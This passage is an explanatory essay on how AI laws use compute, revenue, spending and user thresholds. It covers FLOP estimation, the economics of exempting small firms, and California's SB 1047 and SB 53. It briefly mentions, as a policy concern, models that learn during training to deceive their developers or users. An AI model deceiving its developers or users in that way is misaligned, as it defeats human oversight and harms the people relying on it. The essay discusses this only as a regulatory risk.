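# Size-neutral and scale-triggered obligations for AI developers

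## Size-neutral rules, scale triggers and how size is measured

Governments have begun to place legal duties on companies and research groups that develop artificial intelligence (AI), such as testing a system for dangerous abilities before release, reporting accidents to an agency, or publishing an account of how they manage risk. Lawmakers disagree about whether each duty should bind every developer or only the large ones.

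A size-neutral rule applies to everyone who does the regulated thing, whatever their size. Laws against identity fraud, for example, cover AI-assisted fraud whether an individual or a multinational commits it. A scale trigger is a size condition that a developer or its model must meet before a duty applies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, gives examples from other fields. American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue are exempt from some federal record-keeping duties, which spares small firms the paperwork. Banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, which directs the regulator's attention to the banks whose failure would do the most damage. Scale triggers in AI law serve both purposes, which sometimes require different thresholds.

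Where to draw that line is disputed. On 30 November 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed safety cutoff of 10^25 computing operations. He said it could burden smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge, since the leading models use about a hundred times as much, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. California already has a law for the most advanced developers, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), but *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies to cover among the decisions the state faces in carrying it out.

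### What a rule attaches to

Size is one part of a rule's scope. Another is the thing to which the duty attaches: a model, a company or a use.

Model-based rules apply to AI models with certain properties, usually the amount of computing used to train them. Use-based rules apply to what someone does with AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding on loans. Entity-based rules apply to the overall conduct of the company that develops the models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for the entity-based approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* by comparing drugs with banking. Regulators can approve drugs product by product because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because a failure inside it can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. They think advanced AI resembles banking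 because some of its risks lie outside any single model, such as the theft of a valuable training method or an employee's sabotage of the company's safety systems.

Any of these approaches can include a scale trigger. Texas House Bill 1709 was a use-based bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments from businesses that used AI in decisions about jobs, credit or housing, but exempted small businesses. SB 53 combines a model-based and an entity-based trigger. It defines "frontier models" as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and "large frontier developers" as developers of such models that had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers that meet both triggers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

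### Four measures of size

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Compute is the most common measure in AI law, largely because developers have to budget for chips and can therefore estimate the figure before training starts. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) add in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, that outsiders such as cloud companies could check the figure without seeing trade secrets. However, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no jurisdiction has yet set up an independent technical means of verifying what developers report.

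Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, and capabilities as a proxy for the harm it might cause, because compute is easier to measure than either. Both proxies can be inaccurate. Better data or training methods can produce a capable model with less compute, and the harm also depends on who gets access to the model and what they do with it.

Revenue is mainly a proxy for a company's ability to bear the cost of compliance. When a committee of the California Assembly added a $100 million revenue threshold to an earlier version of SB 53, it said it wanted to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. Companies already calculate revenue for their accounts and taxes, and auditors can check it. But a law based on the previous calendar year's revenue cannot cover a company that trained a powerful model this year and has sold little so far. Revenue also doesn't measure how much AI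 a company develops. Bommasani and colleagues warn that general measures of company size can cover a very large company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI, and can leave out a small company with an influential model, such as China's DeepSeek.

A trigger based on development spending addresses the first half of that warning, because it counts only money that goes into AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer a sample trigger of $1 billion in a year on research and development of general-purpose AI. It covers a company that spent that much last year or plans to this year, so the duty can begin before the model exists. They expect such a trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, since the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. Spending is a proxy for being among the field's leaders, but it is difficult to decide which spending to include.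 Ball's separate draft statute uses standard American accounting rules and counts spending "predominantly attributable" to frontier AI research and development, including staff and data. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July 2026 bill, also counts security and evaluation, so a developer that spends more on testing its models moves closer to the threshold. The bill adds up spending over 36 months and repeats the calculation on the first day of every month. It also counts affiliated companies together, which prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by splitting into smaller firms.

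The number of users is a proxy for how many people a faulty or harmful system could affect. The European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, places extra duties on those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A company that runs its own service can count its users, though only after release. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and modify, may not know how many people use it. The number of users also doesn't reflect how risky each use is. A thousand people who rely on a model for medical decisions may face more danger than a million who use it to write birthday greetings.

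These differences limit what a law can require. A developer that learns only after release that it has crossed a user threshold cannot go back and follow rules on choosing training data. Self-assessment also causes problems. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier New York AI law that let companies decide whether they were in scope and that met with widespread "null compliance".

Lawmakers could instead base the trigger on a direct test of dangerous ability, such as a model's success at finding software vulnerabilities. Bommasani and colleagues find this promising because it comes closer to the actual concern, but they see no agreement yet on which tests to trust. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that if discovering a dangerous property brings new duties, developers have a reason not to look for it. Size triggers avoid that problem because a company learns its compute and revenue in the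 normal course of business.

### Estimating training compute

For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Tokens are the words and fragments of words that make up its training text. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) explains where the 6 comes from. To process one token, the model performs about two operations for each parameter. The training program then uses about four more per parameter to work out how to adjust the parameters, which brings the total to about six.

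Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This model is above the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act and below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53. Its developer would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach the SB 53 threshold with the same number of parameters.

The formula leaves out some operations. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which credits the approximation to work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, compares it with a count of the operations in each component of the model. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) makes a similar comparison and found that the fuller count was 12 to 20 per cent higher for three models in Meta's Llama 2 family. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) gives a range of 5 to 8 for the multiplier. With those values, the example comes to between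 3.0 and 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which leaves it on the same side of both thresholds. For a model that the formula puts at 9 × 10^25, the range is 7.5 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26, so the choice of method could decide whether the Californian law applies.

A model's design affects the estimate more than the multiplier does. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models are divided into parts and use only some of them at a time, so the formula should count only their active parameters, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) specifies. If the model in the example used only 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its training compute would fall to 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold as well.

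A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware. The European Commission (2025) includes this method in its guidelines for model developers, alongside the one based on a model's architecture. The developer multiplies the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed achieved. About 10,400 chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 per cent of it, would complete the example training run of about 3.6 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. A large gap between the two estimates would suggest that one is wrong.

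The harder problem is deciding which operations to count. Early thresholds were based on the view that about 99 per cent of compute went into the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Ball and Ramakrishnan report that by mid-2025 observers put the later stages at 10 to 20 per cent and expected that share to grow. Much of the growth came from reinforcement learning, which uses compute both to produce many answers and to train the model on the successful ones. Developers also train models on text that other models wrote and restart runs that fail, which raises the question of whether to count the compute used to generate that text or lost in failed runs. Erben and colleagues propose counting all computation that contributes directly to the released model's parameters, with exclusions only on clear criteria. Even a complete total would omit the compute a model uses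 to answer questions. Using more of it can improve the answers considerably, but *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that existing compute thresholds do not address it.

### Two errors and the notch

Any threshold will cover some developers or models that pose little danger and miss some that pose a great deal, because risk rises gradually and a threshold uses a proxy for risk to divide everyone into two groups. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn conclude in *Beyond FLOPs* that compute thresholds will always err in both directions.

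Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. If lawmakers raise it from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the 400-billion-parameter model is no longer covered, whether it is harmless or not. Combining triggers has a similar effect. A law that applies only to developers with both high compute and high revenue covers fewer harmless developers but misses more dangerous ones, and a law that applies when either condition is met does the reverse. Only a better proxy can reduce both errors. One attempt at a closer fit was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, which set a general threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

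The case for a given compute threshold also changes over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate, a threshold one hundred times below the frontier, such as the one Sacks criticised, matches the largest models of a little over three years earlier. Whether that is too low depends on the threshold's purpose. It is out of date if the aim is to supervise the few leading developers. But if models become dangerous at that level, they remain dangerous after larger ones arrive, and cheaper chips have since allowed more developers to train them.

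The harm from an error depends on the duty. An unnecessary one-page notice does little harm, while an unnecessary annual audit may use up a start-up's money. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that compute, if lawmakers use it at all, works best as an easy first filter for finding developers that deserve a closer look. Many laws partly follow this approach by using tiers, which add duties in steps for larger developers or models.

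Each step creates a notch, a point at which a small increase in size brings a sudden jump in obligations. Suppose a set of duties costs $2 million a year and begins at $500 million in revenue. A company with $499 million in revenue that wins a $5 million contract, and makes a $500,000 profit on it, would cross the threshold and end up $1.5 million worse off. It might decline the contract, delay it, or try to book the revenue elsewhere. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* notes that some observers see such a "regulatory cliff" in SB 53. Compute thresholds also create notches. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that developers might stop training just below the threshold and release models that make more errors than they would have after further training.

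### Four imagined developers

Who counts as large depends on the measure. The four developers below are imaginary, and each is large or small in a different way.

| | A: large lab | B: funded start-up | C: companion-app company | D: university group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | General-purpose models for the public | A preview of a general-purpose model, sold to a few firms | A chatbot that acts as a friend or partner | A biology model |
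| Training compute | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP of its own, on a model trained with 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Yearly revenue | $20 billion | $20 million | $3 million | None |
| AI spending over three years | $30 billion | $2 billion | Small | Small |
| Users | 300 million | A few firms | 2 million registered | Not counted |

Developer A is large by every measure. Developer B used more than half as much compute as A but has a thousandth of A's revenue, so a revenue trigger can exempt B even if its model is nearly as capable as A's.

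C fine-tuned another developer's open-weight model, meaning it trained the model further on a smaller set of data. This used one five-thousandth of the original compute. Whether C's model counts as large or tiny depends on whether the law adds the original developer's compute to C's. Neither compute total reflects C's two million users, who may include children and people in distress.

D's compute is one-fifth of the general threshold in Europe and one-fiftieth of the one in California, and D has no revenue. A size-neutral duty to test biology models would still apply to D if its model could help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

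## The theoretical case for exempting small developers and the case against

Whether a group such as D should have to test its biology model depends on what the testing costs and how much harm it prevents. Economists have studied this trade-off since at least the 1980s, mostly for rules on pollution, securities and employment. Their main argument for exempting small firms is that some compliance costs are the same for small firms as for large ones.

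### Fixed costs and the basic argument

A company that faces a new rule has to find out what the rule requires, design procedures and train its staff. Most of this work is about the same for a small company as for a large one. The legal scholar Steven Bradford (*Does Size Matter?*, 2004) gave the example of American securities law, under which a company prepares much the same disclosure document whether it sells $1 million or $100 million of securities. If the document cost $200,000, it would equal 20 per cent of the smaller sale and 0.2 per cent of the larger one.

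In *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering*, Brock and Evans (1985) used a model to show that when larger firms can comply more cheaply per unit of output, tiering can leave some people better off than a uniform rule would, and nobody worse off. This holds only under certain circumstances. Bradford reports that they also saw dangers in tiering, because lighter rules can keep inefficient small firms in business and encourage larger firms to shrink to qualify for them.

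Bradford's own model compares a rule's cost with its benefit at each size of firm. The cost has a fixed part and a part that grows with the firm. The benefit is the harm that the rule prevents, and it grows from zero, since a pollution filter prevents nothing at a factory that produces nothing. If both grow in proportion to size, regulators should exempt a firm when:

size < FC / (β − α)

Here FC is the fixed cost, α is the extra compliance cost for each unit of size, and β is the value of the harm prevented for each unit of size. Bradford assumes that the rule is worthwhile overall, so β is larger than α. The result holds even if costs and benefits are not linear in firm size. If the benefit falls to zero as firms get smaller and the cost does not, the rule always costs more than it is worth below some size.

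But an exemption also has costs. Regulators have to draft and enforce it, companies have to work out whether they qualify, and some will rearrange their business so that they do. Bradford supports an exemption only if it saves more than it costs to run, and accepts that some rules may be better without one.

### A worked example

Imagine 100 small AI developers, each with $5 million in yearly revenue, and a rule that requires safety tests. The rule costs every developer $1 million a year plus 1 per cent of its revenue, and it prevents harm worth 5 per cent of revenue. Bradford's formula then puts the threshold at:

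$1 million / (0.05 − 0.01) = $25 million in revenue

Each small developer would spend $1.05 million to prevent $250,000 of harm. Exempting all 100 saves $105 million in compliance costs but allows $25 million of harm. If the exemption costs $5 million to run, society gains $75 million a year. The rule should still apply to a developer with $10 billion in revenue, which would spend $101 million to prevent $500 million of harm.

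The gain disappears if the small developers are more dangerous than one would expect from their revenue. The table below varies only the harm that the rule would prevent at each small developer.

| Harm prevented per small developer | Compliance costs saved | Cost of running the exemption | Harm no longer prevented | Net effect of exempting all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $105 million | $5 million | $25 million | Gain of $75 million |
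| $1 million | $105 million | $5 million | $100 million | Zero |
| $2 million | $105 million | $5 million | $200 million | Loss of $100 million |

The rule costs each small developer about a fifth of its revenue in every row, and some of them might close. Bradford argues that closures alone do not justify an exemption. Regulators should still apply the rule if it prevents more harm than it costs, including the value lost when firms close.

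Firms may also have cheaper ways to comply. In one of Bradford's examples, five firms would each pay 100 to prevent harm worth 90, so each seems to deserve an exemption. If they merged, they would pay 350 in total to prevent the same combined harm of 450. If the merger itself costs 50, the total cost is 400 and the rule is worthwhile. Bradford counts any loss of competition as part of the cost of merging, and that loss could be large in a field with few leading developers. A small firm can also hire a specialist that spreads the fixed cost over many clients, as American firms have done by buying standardised pension plans.

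### The case against exemption

The legal scholar Richard Pierce opposed special treatment for small firms in *Small Is Not Beautiful* (1998). According to Bradford, Pierce argued that small firms cause a disproportionate share of the harm that regulators try to prevent, and would do so even without exemptions. Bradford answers that this affects where the exemption threshold should be, but there is still a case for having one. Even if the smallest firms cause the most harm per unit of output, a firm with almost no output still causes almost no harm. This is a good answer for pollution or unpaid wages, where harm disappears as the firm shrinks.

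Exemptions also affect which firms produce the harmful output. Kaplow (2017), in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, models a rule that applies only to firms with output above a threshold, and that reduces the harm from each unit without eliminating it. When the regulator raises the threshold, some regulated firms cut their output to escape the rule. Suppose one of them goes from 100 units to 60. Under the rule, each unit caused $2 of harm, for a total of $200. If each unregulated unit causes $3 of harm, the total falls to $180, even though the firm is no longer regulated. If each causes $5 of harm, the total rises to $300.

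In Kaplow's model, compliance costs have no direct effect on the best exemption threshold. A firm that is only just willing to shrink to qualify for the exemption loses as much profit as it saves in compliance costs, so the net effect is the change in harm. A higher threshold also lets firms that were holding their output at the old one expand, and lets firms enter the market that could not have covered the cost of complying. If unregulated output is harmful enough, it is best to exempt no firms, however expensive compliance is. Kaplow cites evidence that American air-quality rules shifted some production to small plants that inspectors rarely visited.

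Lawmakers could still exempt small developers from pre-release duties and rely on lawsuits after something goes wrong. The economist Steven Shavell described this plan's weakness in a 1986 paper on the "judgment-proof problem". A company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so it has little financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount.

Suppose developer B has $200 million in assets and a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion in damage. A $5 million safeguard would halve that chance and reduce the expected damage by $50 million, so it is well worth buying. But B can lose at most $200 million, so halving the chance of that loss is worth only $1 million to B. B is better off financially without the safeguard, even if a court would certainly hold it fully liable.

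Economists commonly treat this problem as a reason to regulate in advance. Kaplow notes the irony that this reasoning often applies most strongly to the firms that are exempt. Compulsory insurance could restore part of the incentive, but only up to the amount an insurer is willing to cover. Large companies have the same problem when the harm is large enough. A developer worth $100 billion could not pay for a $1 trillion disaster.

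### When harm does not grow with sales

Bradford's argument for exemption depends on the benefit of a rule falling to zero at the smallest firms. That assumption fails if a developer with no sales could release a model that helps someone cause an epidemic. The rule then has a second benefit, which is the same for a developer of any size. If H stands for the expected harm that the rule prevents in this way at each developer, the condition for exemption becomes:

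size < (FC − H) / (β − α)

When H is as large as the fixed cost, the threshold is zero and no developer should be exempt. In the worked example, the fixed cost is $1 million. For a disaster that would cause $10 billion in damage, H reaches $1 million if the rule reduces each developer's yearly chance of causing it by one in 10,000. If the reduction is only one in a million, H is $10,000 and the threshold hardly changes from the original. Nobody can measure probabilities this small with any confidence, so people who agree about compliance costs can still disagree about exemptions.

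H also depends on whether the duty works. If a reporting form changes nobody's behaviour, it prevents no disasters, however dangerous the developer is, so the ordinary case for exempting small firms from the paperwork still applies.

An average can also hide large differences among small developers. If one in a hundred works with dangerous biological data and the rest make harmless office tools, most of the cost of regulating all hundred is wasted, but a general exemption leaves out the one developer that needs the rule. Bradford says regulators should measure size by the quantity that the benefits of regulation increase with, such as working hours for a minimum wage or the amount discharged for pollution, and use a proxy only where that quantity is hard to observe. For catastrophic harm from AI, that quantity would be dangerous capability, for which sales are a poor proxy.

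Avoidance also has different effects when the firm is an AI developer. In Kaplow's model, a firm that shrinks to escape a rule may do less harm because it produces less. An AI developer that turns down contracts to stay below a revenue threshold still has the same model, with the same potential for catastrophe. A developer that stays below a compute threshold by training a smaller model may end up with a less dangerous model, unless it makes up the difference with better methods.

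### The argument for entity-based rules

Ball and Ramakrishnan want lawmakers to decide which developers to regulate by their characteristics as companies, not by a compute threshold. They don't object to proxies in general, but they think compute is becoming a worse one. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason before it answers, and a much smaller version called o1-mini. O1-mini outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly used less than 10^26 operations. A fixed threshold also goes out of date as computing gets cheaper.

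An agency could keep revising the threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the definition of training compute to become harder to write. Suppose a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and its developer uses that design to train a new model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the law covers the new model because of its origins. American states might reach different answers, and developers would have a reason to choose whichever calculation kept them exempt.

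They also object that danger can come from a combination of models. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large model. A capable AI agent without knowledge of how to make pathogens might become dangerous if its developer also has a weaker model with that knowledge. A rule that applies to each model separately might cover neither case.

A model-based law also has to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their existing models, and requiring a full safety disclosure after every minor change would make little sense. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a company could instead report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities in any of its systems, and separately on any major decision likely to increase the risk. The law would then not need to define a new model.

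They therefore suggest, as an example, a trigger of $1 billion a year in research and development spending. They argue that a figure this high would spare start-ups and concentrate the government's limited technical expertise on a few companies. They also think generalist lawmakers could more easily follow changes in companies' spending than changes in AI models.

Much of the argument supports company-wide duties more than it supports a spending trigger. A law could use compute to select developers and then regulate everything they do, including how they protect their secrets and combine their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that such a law would have many of the same benefits and call it a possible intermediate step. The separate argument for a spending trigger is that it is simpler than a compute trigger and would stay accurate for longer. It would probably continue to identify the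 leading companies. But if better methods make a given capability cheaper, companies could develop dangerous models while spending less and less, and a fixed $1 billion trigger would miss more of those companies.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider whether a company might divide its spending among subsidiaries to avoid the trigger. They reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, such as the tests of common control in banking. They also think any attempt to evade the trigger would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier. Their reply is convincing for well-known laboratories, which are the companies the trigger is designed to cover.

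They find it harder to answer the objection that a small firm may build a dangerous model. They concede that entity-based rules may not be adequate if dangerous capabilities spread widely, but maintain that the rules would still be necessary. The most advanced developers would continue to create risks, such as models that learn to deceive their developers during training. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" to the question of how to regulate everyone behind the frontier.

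Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that if only a manageable number of smaller firms had a certain dangerous capability, lawmakers could write a separate entity-based scheme for them. If many people had it, governments might consider strict limits on possessing and using powerful models, but these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about large investments in protecting critical infrastructure from attack.

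All this is a good argument for regulating the largest developers, but it gives no reason to exempt the others. Developer B spent $2 billion over three years. If it spent evenly, that was about $670 million a year, and it never met the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention that a law could cover developers that meet either a spending or a compute condition. With a compute condition of 10^26 operations, such a law would cover B. It would still not cover D, whose biology model is small by both measures.

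### Compute as a first filter

Supporters of compute thresholds reply that regulators need to know which models to examine before anyone can use them. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an opinion article from late 2024, makes this case for abilities that models may soon acquire, such as helping an amateur build a biological weapon. Language models trained with more compute had consistently been the most capable, so new dangers would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute.

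The article proposes a two-stage system. Regulators would set a threshold above the compute of existing models, and developers would test every model that exceeded it for dangerous capabilities. Only a model whose tests revealed a danger would face restrictions. If no tests revealed a danger, regulators could raise the threshold for the next generation.

A compute threshold suits such a system because developers know a model's training compute before release. Without any threshold, developers would have to run expensive tests on thousands of models, nearly all of them harmless, and many start-ups could not afford them. Training with a lot of compute is expensive, so a developer above the threshold can usually pay for tests. B, for example, has only $20 million in revenue but could fund several million dollars of testing from its $2 billion budget.

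Transformer also suggests ways to deal with models like o1. Lawmakers could count the compute used in reinforcement learning or in answering questions, or they could extend the duty to any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. The article admits that this last option is "a bit of a fudge". It would also require someone to test small models to find out whether they perform as well as large ones, which the threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

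The filter is most useful while no model has the dangerous ability. Once a large model has it, smaller models may acquire it through better training methods. Raising the threshold would then exempt models that regulators have good reason to fear. The article deliberately leaves aside whether thresholds should rise or fall in the long run. Its argument supports using a compute threshold as an early warning but does not show that models below the threshold will remain safe to exempt.

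### Size-neutral rules on harmful uses

Another approach is to regulate what people do with AI and apply the same rules to everyone. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) prefers this to any size trigger. It invests in AI start-ups, so it has a financial interest in sparing them duties. In the firm's recorded conversation *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, investing partner Guido Appenzeller and head of AI policy Matt Perault compare AI with databases and web servers. Governments prohibit certain websites but do not restrict who may develop the web servers that run them.

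Perault says that small companies should obey such laws like everyone else. Appenzeller gives the example of the law against sexual images of children, which has led nearly every image-generation site to filter its output for them, whatever the company's size. He also argues that limits on development in the United States would do little to stop criminals, who can download powerful open-weight models from China or Europe.

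This approach suits harms that a particular person or company causes and can pay for. A size-neutral law against fraud needs no estimate of anyone's compute and creates no notch. It would also apply to C, the companion-app company, if C deceived its users about how it handled their private conversations. The approach works less well for catastrophes. The threat of punishment may not deter someone who intends to cause mass death, and the judgment-proof problem leaves victims without full compensation. The availability of foreign models weakens the case for purely national limits on development, but it does not show that punishing misuse afterwards will be enough.

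Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some harms begin with the model rather than its user. If a model has learned in training to deceive people, its users may be unable to detect this and may be among the victims. A rule on how customers use the model cannot correct a fault that only its developer could have found.

They also dispute the idea that use-based rules are a light burden. Their main example is Texas House Bill 1709, which they argue defined decisions so broadly that an employer might have needed an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, where an algorithm determines who sees the ad. Their imagined employer is a small business, which the bill exempted, but the same reading would apply to a larger one. The example counts against broad paperwork duties for everyday uses of AI, but it is a weak objection to a16z's proposal, which is mainly to enforce existing prohibitions.

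### The case for revenue thresholds

If lawmakers insist on regulating development, a16z would prefer that they base exemptions on revenue. Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue that compute and training costs do not distinguish start-ups from large companies, because a start-up with only a few employees can raise a great deal of money and spend most of it on computing. In a later conversation, Appenzeller says that some start-ups have spent $100 million on training within their first 12 months, and describes companies of seven people, most with doctorates in computer science and none with legal experience.

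The two also object that it is unclear what many models cost. If one company spends $10 million adapting a model that another company spent $40 million to train, the cost could be counted as $10 million or $50 million. Their real example is a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training Meta's open-weight Llama model on examples of reasoning. They estimate that the final training run cost less than $1,000, while all the related research at both companies cost closer to $1 billion.

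This is a serious problem for a law that adds up every cost in a model's history. A law can avoid most of the problem by counting only what each company itself spends, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger does, but a company could then adapt a powerful model very cheaply and stay exempt.

Revenue is easier to assign to a company, and Appenzeller and Perault argue that a business with high revenue can afford lawyers and auditors. For harms that increase with the number of customers, revenue may also roughly indicate how much damage a faulty product could do. But it is an imperfect guide to a company's resources, since B has little revenue and a great deal of investors' money. a16z acknowledges the opposite exception, a company that reached $500 million in annualised revenue after about 15 months of sales with only tens of employees.

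The level of the threshold matters as much as what it measures. Appenzeller and Perault think a Colorado proposal to exempt developers with up to $5 million in revenue would leave too many start-ups covered. They write more favourably of a Texas proposal with a $100 billion threshold, which would exempt even A, with its $20 billion in revenue and 300 million users. A threshold of $500 million would cover A but exempt B, C and D.

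In the same conversation, Appenzeller also doubts that larger models are more dangerous, because a developer can train a small model to be very good at one specialised task, such as answering questions about rockets. If he is right, a small company with a specialised model may need safety testing as much as a large company does, and having revenue below a threshold is no reason to exempt it from safety duties.

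## The legislative record of California's SB 1047

California's legislators spent much of 2024 debating whether a model's size indicates how dangerous it is. Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), by Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes such as biological attacks. The bill's definition of a large model changed repeatedly between February and August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he disagreed with basing the requirements on size.

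### The federal threshold

The bill took its main threshold from President Biden's October 2023 Executive Order 14110. The order directed the Commerce Department to require regular reports from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April 2024 hearing, the reports would cover training, cybersecurity, possession of the model's parameters and test results. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the reporting threshold was 10^23 operations.

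Developers A and B would have had to report under the general threshold. D, the university group, would have had to report under the lower threshold if it trained its model mainly on biological sequences, because it used 20 times that amount of compute. C, the companion-app company, would not have had to report, since even training the model it adapted took only half of 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

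SB 1047 copied the general threshold but not the one for biology. It also imposed much heavier duties at that threshold, including safety plans, the ability to shut a model down and, in later versions, outside audits. A threshold that is good enough for reporting requirements may be too crude for these duties.

### The first definition

Wiener, the bill's author, said in an explanation that the Senate Judiciary Committee printed that no model had yet used 10^26 operations and that the largest had used about 10^25. Tests of those models had found warning signs but no catastrophic abilities, and average performance rose predictably with compute. He therefore thought it prudent to start testing at the next order of magnitude.

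Early versions of the bill had a second test for coverage. The April text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) also covered any model trained with enough compute to match the performance expected of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. This was meant to keep the law up to date as training became more efficient. If better methods let a developer reach that level with 4 × 10^25 operations, the bill would still apply.

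A coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody could tell what the second route meant in practice. It also called the definition both too broad and too narrow, because a small model could be more dangerous than a large one. The committee agreed that the wording was unclear and asked who would decide which performance tests counted. Wiener promised to clarify the wording.

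The table shows how the definition developed.

| Version | New models covered | Treatment of fine-tuned models | Exemptions and updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Over 10^26 operations, or enough compute for similar performance | Exempt from most duties | Developer can certify that a model lacks dangerous abilities |
| Early June | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute costs | No longer exempt as a derivative above 25 per cent of the original model's compute | Certification remains |
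| After the 18 June hearing | Same | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations | No certification; an agency can change the compute thresholds from 2027 |
| Final, August | Same | Covered from 3 × 10^25 operations if the compute cost over $10 million | Same |

### The $100 million condition

Wiener dropped the second route rather than just clarifying it, and added a cost condition: a model would now have to pass 10^26 operations and also cost at least $100 million to train. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, a report of a town hall event, he announced the change while answering critics who said the bill would hurt open-source developers. "We're not looking to cover startups," he said.

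The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called this "the big change that severely weakens" the bill. Previously, a model could qualify through either compute or performance. After the change, it had to meet two conditions, neither of which measured performance. This made the bill easier to apply but removed the protection against better training methods.

The cost condition also covers fewer new models as computing gets cheaper. Developers had to value their compute at average cloud prices when training began, whether they rented or owned the chips. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours on chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, running at 40 per cent of that speed. The run costs $139 million at $2 an hour, so the bill applies, but at $1 an hour it costs $69 million and the same model is not covered. The bill also raised the dollar threshold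 each year with inflation, which would have widened the gap between the threshold and falling compute costs.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for the hearing on 18 June, recognised part of this problem. The committee gave a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, the power to change the compute threshold from 2027. It reasoned that a model trained with 10^25 operations might prove dangerous, or that models trained with 10^26 might prove harmless and overwhelm the agency with paperwork. But the agency could not change the $100 million cost threshold, so the legislature would have to pass another law if dangerous models came to cost less than that to train.

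### The limited duty exemption

Early versions of the bill included an exemption based on a model's danger instead of its size. To claim it, a developer had to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a "hazardous capability", such as helping someone cause mass casualties with a biological weapon. One way to qualify was to show that the model would perform worse than an existing model that clearly lacked such capabilities. Legislators first called this a "positive safety determination". In April they renamed it the "limited duty exemption" and made it optional for developers to assess whether they qualified.

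A developer would have to make this assessment before training. The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a developer cannot test a model that does not exist and, in the Chamber's reading, could not train the model until it had made the assessment. The Senate Judiciary Committee replied that this misread the bill, and that a developer unable to rule out danger could still train the model if it first put safeguards in place. The committee expected most developers to be unable to rule out danger, so the exemption might have helped few of them.

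The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June, so every developer of a covered model would have to write a safety plan and assess the risks. The committee accepted that assessing a model before training was confusing. It also argued that if models above the threshold are inherently risky, it makes little sense to exempt some of them completely.

The June change solved the timing problem by removing the exemption for harmless models. Compute had previously served partly as a first filter, since harmless models above the threshold could still be exempted. After June, the bill covered a large model even if tests showed that it was harmless. The committee could have kept the exemption and moved it to after training, as the Senate version already allowed.

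### Fine-tuned models

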